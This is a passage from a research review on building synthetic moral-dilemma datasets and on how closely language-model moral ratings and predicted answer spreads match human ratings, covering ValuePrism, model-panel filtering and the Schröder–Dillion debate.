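An earlier project, *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), gave people a much larger part in the writing and the checking. The researchers took 1.3 million situations that people had typed into a public demonstration of Delphi and used a smaller model to filter them down to 31,000. GPT-4 then listed the values, rights and duties that bore on each situation, explained each one, and marked whether it supported the action, opposed it or could do either. For "robbing for eating", it marked survival and a right to food as supporting the action, and justice and a right to property as opposing it. The dataset, ValuePrism, has 218,000 entries, about seven per situation. The researchers later used it to train a model called Kaleido.

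Generating all the entries cost $1,043.80, or about half a cent each. Having people check a tenth of them cost $4,680, or about 21 cents each. At that rate, checking the whole dataset would have cost about 45 times as much as generating it.

Three MTurk workers reviewed each entry in the sample. All three rated 91% of the entries as good, and all three accepted GPT-4's marking of support or opposition for 87%. Of the individual ratings of entries, 97% were approvals. If three people each rejected 3% of entries at random, all three would approve 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 of them, which is also 91%, so the workers hardly ever rejected the same entries.

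Their kappa was only 0.04, which Sorensen and colleagues rightly attribute to the lopsided answers. But several workers should still have rejected each clearly bad entry. Either the dataset contained very few such entries and most rejections were slips or matters of taste, or the workers approved almost anything that sounded reasonable. The 91% figure fits both explanations.

The workers could also add values, rights or duties that GPT-4 had missed, but did so only 0.35% of the time. A second study had very different results. The researchers recruited 613 Americans through CloudResearch, aiming for a diverse group, and asked them about 683 entries for 100 situations. Participants agreed with the entries 81% of the time, but indicated that a perspective was missing 30% of the time.

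Agreement was probably lower because the question was more personal, since people can accept that a value is relevant to somebody without sharing it. Only 8% agreed that tenants might have a duty of gratitude to tip their landlord, and 24% agreed that Somali pirates who ransom a ship to feed their families are pursuing justice.

The gap between 0.35% and 30% is harder to dismiss, although the 30% is inflated. Many people answered only "Yes" without naming the missing perspective, or wrote something that didn't fit the categories of values, rights and duties. The 0.35% is probably too low, because adding an entry took more thought than approving the ones on the screen. Neither number is a good estimate of how often GPT-4 left out something important, but the gap shows that the result depends heavily on how researchers ask the question.

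### A filter made of models

Some recent designs have no human check. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can predict which side of a dilemma it will choose after reasoning at length. They needed dilemmas without an obvious answer, so they had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash write one for every combination of six moral conflicts (such as truth against harm), five relationships (such as a stranger or a close relative), five settings and five complications, for a total of 750. For example, combining truth against harm, a close relative, a domestic setting and an irreversible choice might produce a story about whether Dana should tell her brother where she really was on Saturday.

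A panel of three models then decided which dilemmas were controversial. It consisted of Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, Moonshot's Kimi-K2 and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. Each model gave its probabilities of choosing option A and option B five times, and the researchers averaged the five answers. They measured disagreement with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD):

$$\mathrm{JSD} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3}\sum_{i \in \{A,B\}} P_k(i)\,\ln\frac{P_k(i)}{M(i)}$$

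Here $P_k(i)$ is model $k$'s average probability of choosing option $i$, and $M(i)$ is the mean of the three models' probabilities. The divergence is 0 when the models give identical probabilities and grows as their probabilities differ more. Naphade and colleagues kept the 196 dilemmas with a divergence above 0.2. The table applies the formula to invented answers.

| Probability of choosing A (three models) | What the models do | JSD | Outcome |
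|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.90, 0.10 | Two are confident of A, one of B | 0.36 | Kept |
| 0.70, 0.50, 0.30 | They lean mildly in different directions | 0.05 | Dropped |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | All three are torn | 0 | Dropped |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | All three are confident of A | 0 | Dropped |

The formula treats a dilemma that leaves every model undecided the same as one that is easy for every model. It keeps cases where models give fairly confident but conflicting answers, which is a narrower category than what people usually call a hard choice.

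Disagreement among models may also be a poor indicator of disagreement among people. If all three models confidently labeled Dana's lie wrong, the filter would drop her story, even though our five annotators split three to two on it. One model's unusual training could also produce a split over a question that few people find difficult. The original experiment isn't undermined, because it concerned only how well models predict themselves. But the 196 dilemmas are not evidence about what divides people, and anyone reusing them for that purpose would need to collect human judgments first.

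The filter also undoes much of the grid's work. Since each combination had one dilemma, 554 of the 750 combinations have none left.

### Other sets, and more demanding checks

A panel of models may miss human disagreement because the models' moral preferences are so alike. In *From Stability to Inconsistency*, Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google and found markedly similar moral profiles. Most models chose actions based on care or fairness and rarely chose those based on loyalty or sanctity.

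Their own test items were also synthetic. GPT-4o wrote more than 2,500 dilemmas, each with six possible actions, one for each "foundation" in a psychological theory of morality: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. GPT-4o then graded the dilemmas on 20 questions, such as whether the six actions were equally convincing. The researchers kept 1,079 dilemmas that had high grades and represented the foundations evenly. One author graded a tenth of the dilemmas by hand, and GPT-4o's grades agreed with hers in over 92% of cases. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the grades were favourable, because if nearly all were, a grader who approved everything would have agreed with her about as often.

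The example Jotautaitė and colleagues print shows that such grading can miss a poor fit between an action and the moral foundation it is meant to represent. A manager discovers a security flaw in a software product, and the action meant to represent sanctity is to stop other projects and concentrate on "cleansing the software". Sanctity in this theory concerns purity and sacred things, so a thorough repair is a strained example. They acknowledge that some foundations were harder to represent than others. This could have affected their main result, since models may have passed over sanctity partly because its options were less natural.

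Human approval of test items is more informative when some of the items are designed to fail. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, 2025) uses such items in a benchmark for AI systems that help people think through moral problems. GPT-4o and its smaller version wrote scenarios, possible actions and consequences, and derived a rule of conduct from a moral value. The models then argued both that an action followed the rule and that it broke it, which ensured that some arguments were plausible but wrong. Human judges from a pool of eight, all with at least graduate-level education, marked each argument as correct or incorrect. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.70 on this task and 0.68 on the harder question of how convincingly the model had derived the rule from the value.

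These judges clearly distinguished good items from bad ones, which ValuePrism's workers may not have done. But they were assessing arguments, which is separate from whether the scenarios resembled real life. All the scenarios imitated four published dilemmas.

*D2VBench* (Hao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used the most human labour. Starting from 158 value concepts, models wrote 10,000 dilemmas in Chinese, each with four possible actions. Two annotators with at least a master's degree reviewed every dilemma, and an expert settled their disagreements. Annotators also rewrote the dilemmas to make the right action harder. In one draft, a pesticide dealer's products are poisoning a river, but his customers complain that the alternatives are slow and expensive. The annotators added a government ban due in three months, a father who accuses him of betraying family tradition, and competitors who threaten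 a boycott. Such rewriting makes the test more demanding, but fewer people will have faced anything like the resulting dilemmas.

### What a human check can establish

The six projects asked people quite different questions.

| Source | What people examined | What they judged |
|---|---|---|
| Sorensen and colleagues | A tenth of the entries | Whether each was relevant and its direction correct |
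| Sorensen and colleagues, second study | 683 entries | Whether they agreed, and whether anything was missing |
| Chiu and colleagues | 90 matches with Reddit posts | Whether the two stories were similar |
| Naphade and colleagues | Nothing | – |
| Jotautaitė and colleagues | A tenth of the dilemmas | Whether they followed the writing rules |
| Galatolo and colleagues | Arguments for and against | Whether the reasoning was sound |
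| Hao and colleagues | Every dilemma | Whether it was clear, logical and close to daily life |

Reviewers can reliably catch a story that makes no sense, an argument that contradicts itself or an action that doesn't answer the question, but they are much less likely to notice an omission. A reviewer who sees loyalty listed for Dana's story only has to judge whether it matters, but she has to think of a missing consideration herself. The seven sensible entries she has just read make the list look complete, which anchors her judgment as a label would.

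A small group of reviewers, however careful, will probably miss a consideration that few people would raise. If 5% of people would raise a certain consideration, such as a religious one, the chance that at least one of three reviewers raises it is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. With 20 reviewers, the chance is about 64%. A dataset can therefore pass review by three people and still lack most minority concerns. Researchers would learn more by asking people to write down their own considerations before showing them the model's list.

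Approval also doesn't show that a dilemma is common. Most people would call the drug company story realistic, because such things happen. Far more people have to decide whether to stay in a dull but secure job, which is closer to what the seed said. None of these checks measured how often people face the dilemmas, although it would be simple to ask a sample of people whether they or someone they know had been in such a situation.

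When researchers report a single score, it depends on how often each topic appears in the dataset. Suppose a model matches people's verdicts on 90% of dilemmas about honesty and 60% of all others. It would score 75% on a dataset in which half the dilemmas concern honesty, and 66% if only a fifth do. The whole difference comes from the mix of topics, which was partly determined by the model that wrote the dilemmas.

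### Cost, coverage and novelty

Researchers give three main reasons for using synthetic scenarios, and the evidence for them is uneven. One is cost, and the case for it is strong when models are used for drafting. Sorensen and colleagues judged that paying crowdworkers to produce a dataset as large as ValuePrism would be prohibitively expensive. But the savings shrink when researchers also want to learn what people think of the material. In Sorensen and colleagues' second study, around 45 people gave an opinion on each of 683 entries. The study cost $3,562.95, or about $5 per entry, which is roughly a thousand times the cost of generating one.

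The evidence that models give better coverage is mixed. Sorensen and colleagues report an anecdotal impression from early trials that GPT-4 listed a wider range of considerations than they did, though their own lists were more accurate. They also compared ValuePrism with 41 rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and found a match for all but one, protection from arbitrary interference with privacy. Even that is nearly covered, since their printed examples include a "right to privacy". This comparison is more informative than asking reviewers what is missing, because no model wrote the list of rights. It shows that the rights appear somewhere in the dataset, though perhaps not in every situation where they matter.

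A grid like that of Naphade and colleagues guarantees variety along the dimensions its designers thought of, but the writing model's tendencies shape everything else. The stories in DailyDilemmas lean towards truthfulness, and their values include nothing related to surprise or awe. Chiu and colleagues also warn that GPT-4 may have given the stories a Western outlook. They recognise that their comparison with Reddit couldn't reveal this, because Reddit's users are mostly Western too.

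New items avoid the memorization risk of public datasets. Jotautaitė and colleagues see the same risk in standard psychological questionnaires, which are short and widely discussed online. It also applies to Reddit posts. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) compared advice from models and people on 50 posts from between April 2022 and April 2024. The researchers acknowledge that some of the posts may have been in the models' training data, since GPT-4o's extended to October 2023.

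A newly generated dilemma avoids that problem, at least in its exact wording, until later models train on it. The underlying story may still have appeared in a model's training data. DailyDilemmas started from actions in a dataset that had been online since 2020, and Galatolo and colleagues' scenarios copied the pattern of published dilemmas.

Chiu and colleagues add an ethical reason for using synthetic stories. People who describe their private conflicts on Reddit may not know that researchers will use their posts. Synthetic stories expose nobody, which is an advantage regardless of how realistic they are.

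### Whether forum posts are still human

Researchers can use recent online posts instead of having a model write new scenarios. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) used 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole dated January to March 2025, chosen for their recency to reduce overlap with training data. However, people who posted in 2025 could have asked a chatbot to draft or polish their stories.

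The number of people who use language models to write posts on moral advice forums is unknown. The closest evidence comes from *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026), which compared 26 Reddit communities where people ask for information with 90 hobby communities. After ChatGPT's launch, the share of AI-written posts rose by two to three percentage points more in the informational communities. The total share of AI-written posts could be higher, because this figure measures only the difference between the two groups. Ibrahim and Zaki found no such difference for comments. If the same holds for r/AmItheAsshole, where users give verdicts in comments, AI writing may affect the verdicts less than the stories.

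*AI Rules?* (2024) checked a large set of Reddit communities for rules on AI-generated content at two points in time and found that the share with such rules doubled from 0.6% to 1.2%. These rules show that moderators were concerned, but they are weak evidence of how much members used chatbots.

Some researchers still prefer older material. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) draws on 102,998 posts, the latest from April 2020. Like the datasets of that year, these posts predate ChatGPT but are probably in the training data of newer models, so they are better suited to studying how people judge one another than to testing a language model.

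## Whether model ratings can replace people's average moral ratings

When a model supplies the judgment itself, no person has to read Dana's story. Researchers who consider this usually want the average rating rather than any one person's answer, so the test is how close the model's rating comes to the average that people would have given.

### The case for replacement

The idea of replacing people's average moral ratings with a model's gained support from early success with a different kind of labelling. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023), in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, gave ChatGPT 6,183 tweets and news articles to label for features such as relevance to a topic, stance and framing. Measured against the labels of trained research assistants, ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate than MTurk workers on average. It cost less than a third of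 a cent per label, about a thirtieth of the MTurk price. The saving would be larger for average moral ratings, because one model answer would replace a group of people. At those prices, ratings of 1,000 scenarios by 50 people each would cost about $4,500, and one model rating of each would cost $3.

ChatGPT was also more consistent. Two runs gave the same label 91% of the time, or 97% at a setting that made its output less random, compared with 79% for two research assistants and 56% for two MTurk workers. But two runs of one model aren't independent judgments, and a model that misread a category the same way every time would still produce matching labels. The task also had an agreed standard, which a codebook can't provide for how wrong Dana's lie was. The research assistants followed a written codebook to decide, for example, whether a tweet was about content moderation, and Gilardi and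 colleagues calculated accuracy only on texts where two of the assistants had chosen the same label.

Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's moral ratings of 464 scenarios from earlier psychology studies with the average human ratings and found a correlation of 0.95. According to *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025), the match held across ages and genders. The result suggested that models could stand in for participants in structured tasks of this kind, for example to try out scenarios or make preliminary predictions. The Canberra Times' *Using AI to shape public policy* went further, describing a study of hundreds of moral scenarios with a correlation above 0.93 and concluding that human and AI evaluations were "almost identical".

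### Why correlation isn't agreement

A correlation measures whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together in a straight line. It ignores whether the numbers are the same. Suppose people and a model rate five actions on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical):

| Action | Human average | Model | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −2.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
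| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

The correlation is exactly 1 because every model rating equals 1.5 times the human average plus 0.5. But the model's ratings differ from the human averages by 0.7 points on average, and it rates a neutral action as slightly good.

The mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences, shows what the correlation leaves out:

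$$\mathrm{MSE} = (\bar{m}-\bar{h})^2 + (s_M-s_H)^2 + 2(1-r)\,s_M s_H$$

Here $\bar{m}$ and $\bar{h}$ are the overall averages of the model's and people's ratings, $s_M$ and $s_H$ are the standard deviations of those ratings across scenarios, and $r$ is the correlation between them. The first term is the error from rating everything too high or too low, and the second is the error from using too much or too little of the scale. Only the third term depends on the correlation. In the example, the third term is zero and the other two add up to 0.25 + 0.50 = 0.75.

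A researcher who knew the size of a simple stretch like this could easily correct it, but measuring it requires human ratings. *How well do large language models mirror human cognition of word concepts?* reports a similar problem outside morality. Models' ratings of how easily a word calls up an image correlated strongly with people's, but were spread differently over the scale.

### Exaggerated ratings

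Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes how Matthew Grizzard and colleagues compared moral ratings from two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, with the average ratings that 940 people gave to 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. The ratings were highly correlated, but ChatGPT's differed clearly from people's in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral actions as better than people did, and bad actions as worse.

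The models also gave few distinct scores to the 60 situations. One used only nine and the other 16, whereas the human averages took 57 values. With only nine scores, at least seven situations must share the same one. Some of this difference is expected, because averaging hundreds of people's answers produces many in-between values that no individual would choose. But a researcher who wants to know which of two similar actions people consider worse may find that the model gives both the same score.

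The ratings that Schröder and colleagues report show the same exaggeration. They had people and four models rate 30 of the 464 scenarios again. Ratings from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, correlated 0.99 with people's, but they were further from neutral than the human average on 29 of the 30 scenarios and differed from that average by about 0.9 points on average.

One likely reason is that an average includes the people who disagree. Annotators A, B and C rated Dana's lie 6, 6 and 5, while D and E brought the average down to 4.0. A model that answered like a typical member of the majority would give a rating near 5.7. Disagreement could also be lost when a model chooses between options. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025) tested models on dilemmas about whom a driverless car should spare. People's preference for saving the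 larger group had a strength of 0.6, where 0 means indifference, and GPT-4's was above 0.9. The preference for sparing people who were obeying the law was 0.3 for people and 0.6 for GPT-4. If four in five people prefer an option, a model that always chooses it matches the majority but makes the preference look unanimous.

### Obvious cases make the correlation look better

The 30 scenarios were also easy to rank. People clearly approved of 16 of the original actions, such as rescuing a kitten, and disapproved of the other 14, such as shaking a baby. Every action's average human rating was at least 1.9 points from neutral. A rule that gave all the good actions one score and all the bad actions another would have correlated 0.99 with the human averages, as GPT-4o-mini did.

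Within each group, the model's ratings matched people's much less closely. The correlation was about 0.56 among the bad actions and about −0.1 among the good ones, so the model's ratings didn't predict which good actions people rated highest. It gave one of its highest ratings to turning down a well-paid job at a weapons manufacturer, which people rated lowest of the 16 good actions. People's average ratings of the good actions are close together, but each action had nearly 190 raters, so most of the differences between the averages are not due to chance.

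Moral datasets need these finer distinctions because few researchers would pay to confirm that people object to shaking a baby. They are more likely to ask whether Dana's lie is worse if her brother has nobody else to help him, which might change the average rating by half a point.

Results from dilemmas are less encouraging than those from clear-cut actions. *Experimenting on the psychology of LLMs* (Roth, 2026) reproduces the abstract of an experiment by Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim on the trolley problem and similar cases. They found a "pronounced mismatch" between GPT's decisions and people's, and the result depended heavily on the model. GPT-4 was utilitarian, choosing whatever did the most good overall. Llama-4-scout and Mistral-nemo also leaned strongly utilitarian, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to people. *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026) reports that models choosing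 who should receive a donated kidney prioritized very different attributes than people had in earlier studies. These experiments compared choices rather than ratings, so their results can't be compared directly with a correlation of 0.95, but they suggest that the correlation would be lower for scenarios like Dana's.

Even if a model's ratings matched people's in both ranking and average, they would leave out some things, such as the spread of people's answers and the motives people see behind an action. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) found that models can make moral judgments similar to people's while attributing different motives.

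### Changing a few words

Schröder and colleagues raise the more basic objection that language models learn from text, so they should be expected to handle new text that resembles their training data, but not necessarily new text with a different meaning. The 464 scenarios came from published studies, so they carry the same memorization risk as the public datasets of 2020. A good match on them may therefore be weak evidence of how well a model would predict ratings in a new experiment, which is where researchers would want to use one.

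To test this, they rewrote the 30 scenarios so that most of the words stayed the same but the meaning changed, sometimes by altering a single letter. They recruited 400 people on Prolific, of whom 374 passed an attention check, and randomly assigned each to rate either the originals or the rewritten versions. They warned participants that some behaviours might seem bizarre and asked for ratings anyway. The researchers gave the models the same instructions, plus some example scenarios and ratings, and averaged ten answers to each scenario. One of the four models, Centaur, was a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that other researchers had fine-tuned on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments.

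| Rater | Correlation between own ratings of original and rewritten versions | Correlation with people, originals | Correlation with people, rewritten | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.54 | – | – | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

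Rewriting the scenarios changed people's ratings by more than two points on average, but GPT-4o-mini's by less than half a point. The model's ratings of the rewritten scenarios predicted people's ratings of those same scenarios hardly any better than its ratings of the originals did (0.53 against 0.52). Llama's and Centaur's ratings changed more, though not in the same way as people's, and fine-tuning on psychology experiments made no clear difference.

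Schröder and colleagues conclude that psychologists should not use models as participants. They also cite a mathematical proof that no feasible method can find, from observations alone, a model that responds like people to every possible input. The proof means that models will fail on some inputs, but it doesn't show that these failures are common among the short, everyday stories in moral datasets.

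### The reply

Dillion and a partly new group of co-authors responded in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments—With the Right Prompts* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They pointed out that several rewritten scenarios barely made sense. In one, a person rescues a tree from an injured kitten, and in another, someone closes an elevator door on an elderly mosquito. If people don't know what to make of a sentence, their average rating is a poor standard for a model.

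They took 72 of the original scenarios and wrote a new version of each, changing how much the action helped or harmed, how vulnerable the person affected was, or whether the action was intentional. They recruited 727 people, a sample that matched the US population in age, gender and ethnicity, and compared their ratings with those of four models, including Qwen-3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and GPT-5, the newest of the four, from August 2025.

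| Model | Correlation, originals | Correlation, rewritten | MSE, originals | MSE, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 1.56 | 2.29 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.97 | 0.94 | 1.32 | 1.43 |
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

The correlations stayed high, and the models' errors were on average only 0.08 points larger on the rewritten scenarios, a difference that could be due to chance.

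People also rated how confusing each scenario was. Schröder and colleagues' rewritten scenarios averaged 2.70, compared with 1.45 for the originals they were based on and 1.58 for Dillion's own rewritten set. People also disagreed more about Schröder and colleagues' scenarios. Across all the scenarios, model error was about 0.55 points higher for each additional point of confusion.

On Schröder's scenarios, the models' errors were 1.08 points larger for the rewritten versions than for the originals. After accounting for confusion, the gap fell to 0.63 points but was still statistically significant. After also accounting for people's disagreement, it fell to 0.44 points and was no longer statistically significant. Dillion and colleagues conclude that much of the models' apparent failure came from unclear scenarios.

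### What each side has shown

The two studies both tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, so better models can't explain why their results differed so much. These models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.46 and 0.53 on Schröder's rewritten scenarios, but at 0.89 and 0.94 on Dillion's. The prompts also differed, but most of the difference in results probably comes from the scenarios.

Dillion and colleagues are right that some of those scenarios were poor tests. When people rate "blocked his wife from leaving earth" at −0.06, almost exactly neutral, the number may mean that they had no idea how to answer. But incoherence doesn't account for the worst errors. GPT-4o-mini missed the human average by more than four points on six of the 30 rewritten scenarios:

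| Change to the scenario | People, before and after | GPT-4o-mini, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to free *wrongfully* → *rightfully* convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| *Taking a shortcut* → *running* on a marathon course to win | −2.51 → 1.22 | −3.80 → −3.90 |
| Closing an elevator on an elderly *neighbor* → *mosquito* | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to *shame* → *shave* him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
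| Finding a briefcase and looking for its *owner* → *key* | 3.36 → −0.47 | 3.64 → 3.74 |
| Paying debts before buying *things for oneself* → *food for one's children* | 2.56 → −0.32 | 3.70 → 3.81 |

Of the six examples, only the one about the mosquito is absurd. The other five are understandable, if sometimes odd, and a careful reader would notice that their meaning had changed. GPT-4o-mini gave running a marathon in order to win almost the harshest moral rating on the scale.

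Disagreement among people doesn't explain these errors either. Answers about rightfully convicted prisoners varied the most, with a standard deviation of 2.93. But with nearly 190 raters, the average is still accurate to within about 0.4 points, and the model was off by more than five.

The statistical adjustment is also weaker than it looks because it rests on only 30 pairs of scenarios. The confidence interval for the remaining gap runs from −0.21 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with no gap and with one as large as the original. People may also disagree because a question is morally hard, not just because it is unclear. Dillion and colleagues acknowledge that adjusting for disagreement could hide a weakness in the models, and that the models' worse performance where people disagree is itself a limitation.

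Schröder and colleagues changed the meaning of scenarios while keeping almost all the words, which separates a model that responds to meaning from one that responds to wording. Dillion and colleagues changed both in their rewritten scenarios, so their test is slightly different. Their results show that models can rate new, clearly written scenarios about as well as old ones, which one would not expect from Schröder's argument. The results don't show that a model's ratings will change correctly when a single word reverses the meaning.

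This matters for experiments that compare two versions of a moral story, because if a model's ratings didn't reflect the changed word, the researcher would conclude that the change made no moral difference. Dillion and colleagues report the gap on Schröder's scenarios for their four models combined, so it isn't clear how much GPT-5 contributed to it. Models have improved since, and newer ones may well have overcome this problem. A researcher could check in minutes by running the five coherent pairs through a current model.

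### Whether the models had seen the answers

The original scenarios appeared in studies published between 2015 and 2022. All of them could be in the newer models' training data, but GPT-3.5's training data ends in September 2021, so it could include only the earlier ones. A model might have memorized the published average ratings and repeated them. This seems unlikely to explain the results, since GPT-4o-mini's ratings were off by nearly a point on average and were almost always exaggerated. Or a model might have been trained on so many discussions of kittens, marathons and weapons manufacturers that it responds to familiar phrases. The failures on Schröder's rewritten scenarios look more like this second form of memorization.

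Dillion's new scenarios are the better check because models are unlikely to have seen them. Correlations fell from 0.97 or 0.98 to between 0.89 and 0.95, and the squared error rose for every model, most of all for GPT-3.5. Familiarity with the older scenarios may explain some of the difference, but so may the content of the new ones, since a correlation also tends to fall when actions are less extreme and people's average ratings are closer together. The correlations were still high on the new scenarios, so memorization can't be the main reason for them.

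### How large the remaining errors are

The same results show that the model with the highest correlation does not always agree most closely with people's ratings. GPT-5 had the highest overall correlation, at 0.97, but Qwen had the lowest mean squared error, at 0.57 compared with 1.00 for GPT-5.

An MSE of 1.00 corresponds to a typical error of up to one point on a scale from −4 to 4. When Dillion and colleagues repeatedly split their human raters into two random halves, the halves' averages differed by 0.23 points. An error several times larger than that is big enough to matter in many experiments, although, as they caution, a statistically significant difference between a model and people needn't matter in practice.

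They also report that GPT-5 did not rate actions too high or too low overall. It could still have exaggerated in the way Grizzard and colleagues found, because rating good actions too high and bad ones too low cancels out in the overall average. The MSE suggests that something like this happened. For the original scenarios, GPT-5's correlation was 0.98 and its MSE was 0.90. If its ratings had been exactly as spread out as people's, the MSE could not have exceeded 2 × 0.02 × 4 × 4 = 0.64, even if every rating had been at one end of the scale or the other. GPT-5's ratings must therefore have been either more or less spread out than people's, and probably more, given the earlier studies.

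### Where model ratings are useful

Exaggerated ratings do no harm when a researcher only needs to sort actions into clearly good and clearly bad. GPT-4o-mini rated all 30 original scenarios on the same side of neutral as people did. But it rated eight of the rewritten versions on the opposite side, although people's averages for two of those were close to neutral.

A researcher using a model to estimate how wrong people think something is would need human ratings to correct the model's scale. Critics cited by Schröder and colleagues argue that if a model has to be checked against human data, researchers could just use the human data. This argument is convincing for a study with 30 scenarios, but less so for a dataset with 100,000, where people could rate a few hundred and a model could rate the rest, provided the scenarios people rate are similar to the ones the model rates.

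Models' stated confidence is a poor guide to which of their ratings to distrust. In Dillion's study, GPT-5's confidence had almost no relation to the size of its error (a correlation of −0.02), and GPT-4o-mini made larger errors when it was more confident. Asking models to predict whether people would find a scenario confusing worked better. GPT-5's predictions correlated 0.81 with people's confusion ratings, up from 0.31 for GPT-3.5. Since confusing scenarios tend to produce larger errors, a researcher could use these predictions to decide which scenarios to rewrite or send to human raters first.

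Both sides see a role for models in preparing studies. Schröder and colleagues recommend them for pilot testing and refining materials, as long as researchers record the exact prompts and model versions, try several wordings and models, and check the output against human answers for each new use.

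## Disagreement, motives and culture behind the average rating

A model could match the average rating of Dana's lie exactly and still not show how divided the annotators were or what reasons they had. Researchers can ask a model for this information too, and the quality of the answers depends a lot on how they ask.

### One model asked 500 times

The common way to get a spread of answers from a model is to ask it the same question hundreds of times and treat each answer as another participant's. The answers vary because a language model draws each piece of its output at random from options with different probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws the unlikely ones. The spread of answers depends on how the model's probability is divided among them, and nothing makes that match how opinion is divided among people. If the model puts 95% of its probability on a rating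 of 6 for Dana's lie, about 475 of 500 answers will be 6, even if two people in five would have answered 1 or 2.

Raising a model's temperature adds only limited variety to its answers. *Implicit bias in digital health* tested several models on survey questions about health policy and found that their answers were usually concentrated on one option at any temperature. Alibaba's Qwen 3 chose health spending every time it was asked in Chinese whether a government should spend more on health or cut taxes.

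Asking the model more times doesn't help either. Wu and Dreher point out that the extra answers all come from one system, so they add no independent respondents. The average of 500 answers to Dana's item can look very precise and still be two points from the human average.

### Measuring the distance between two sets of answers

To compare methods, researchers need to measure how far a predicted spread is from the real one. Let $p_i$ be the share of people who choose rating $i$ and $q_i$ the share that the model predicts. The total variation distance (TVD) is

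$$\mathrm{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

It gives the share of predicted answers that would have to move to another rating to match the human ones, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). It ignores how far they would have to move. The earth mover's distance (EMD) counts that as well, by adding up the gaps between the running totals:

$$\mathrm{EMD} = \sum_k \Big|\sum_{i \le k} (p_i - q_i)\Big|$$

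The result is the average number of scale points by which an answer would have to move. On Dana's item, the five annotators answered 1, 2, 5, 6 and 6. Here is how three invented predictions would score:

| Predicted ratings | Predicted average | TVD | EMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers 6 | 6.0 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Everyone answers 4 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| The right pattern, one point too high (2, 3, 6, 7, 7) | 5.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

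The second prediction matches the average exactly but has the worst possible total variation distance (TVD). The third correctly predicts how opinion is divided, but only the earth mover's distance (EMD) reflects this.

### Asking how much people disagree

Dillion and colleagues tested an alternative that treats the model as an estimator of people's answers rather than as a participant. They compared five methods on their 144 moral scenarios, which Americans had rated from −4 to 4:

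- Repeated sampling collects 500 separate ratings from the model.
- Proportions asks once what share of people would choose each rating.
- Mean and standard deviation asks for those two numbers, and a program turns them into a bell curve cut off at the ends of the scale.
- Expanded moments also asks how lopsided the answers would be, how heavy their tails are and whether they would have two peaks.
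- The hybrid averages the proportions and the bell curve.

They repeated the comparison on 36 questions about family values and gender roles from the International Social Survey Programme, which uses nationally representative samples in 32 countries. For Llama 3.3 they added persona prompting, in which the model is told to answer as a person with a given age, religion and so on.

| Method | Scenarios, average of four models: TVD | Scenarios: EMD | Survey, GPT-4.1: TVD | Survey, Llama 3.3: TVD |
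|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 0.61 | 1.22 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Persona prompting | – | – | – | 0.37 |
| Expanded moments | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Proportions | 0.42 | 1.32 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Hybrid | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Mean and standard deviation | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

The survey columns compare the models' predictions with answers pooled across all 32 countries. A third measure, the Jensen–Shannon distance, ranked the methods almost exactly as the TVD did.

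Repeated sampling has the worst TVD in every column, which means that much of the narrowness earlier studies reported came from the method. The best replacement depends on the model. Asking GPT-5 for proportions cut its TVD on the scenarios from 0.54 to 0.27, and no other method did better. Qwen-3-32B gave usable proportions for only 81 of the 144 scenarios, and those were further from people's answers by EMD than its repeated samples. Qwen's results are largely why proportions have the worst average EMD in the table.

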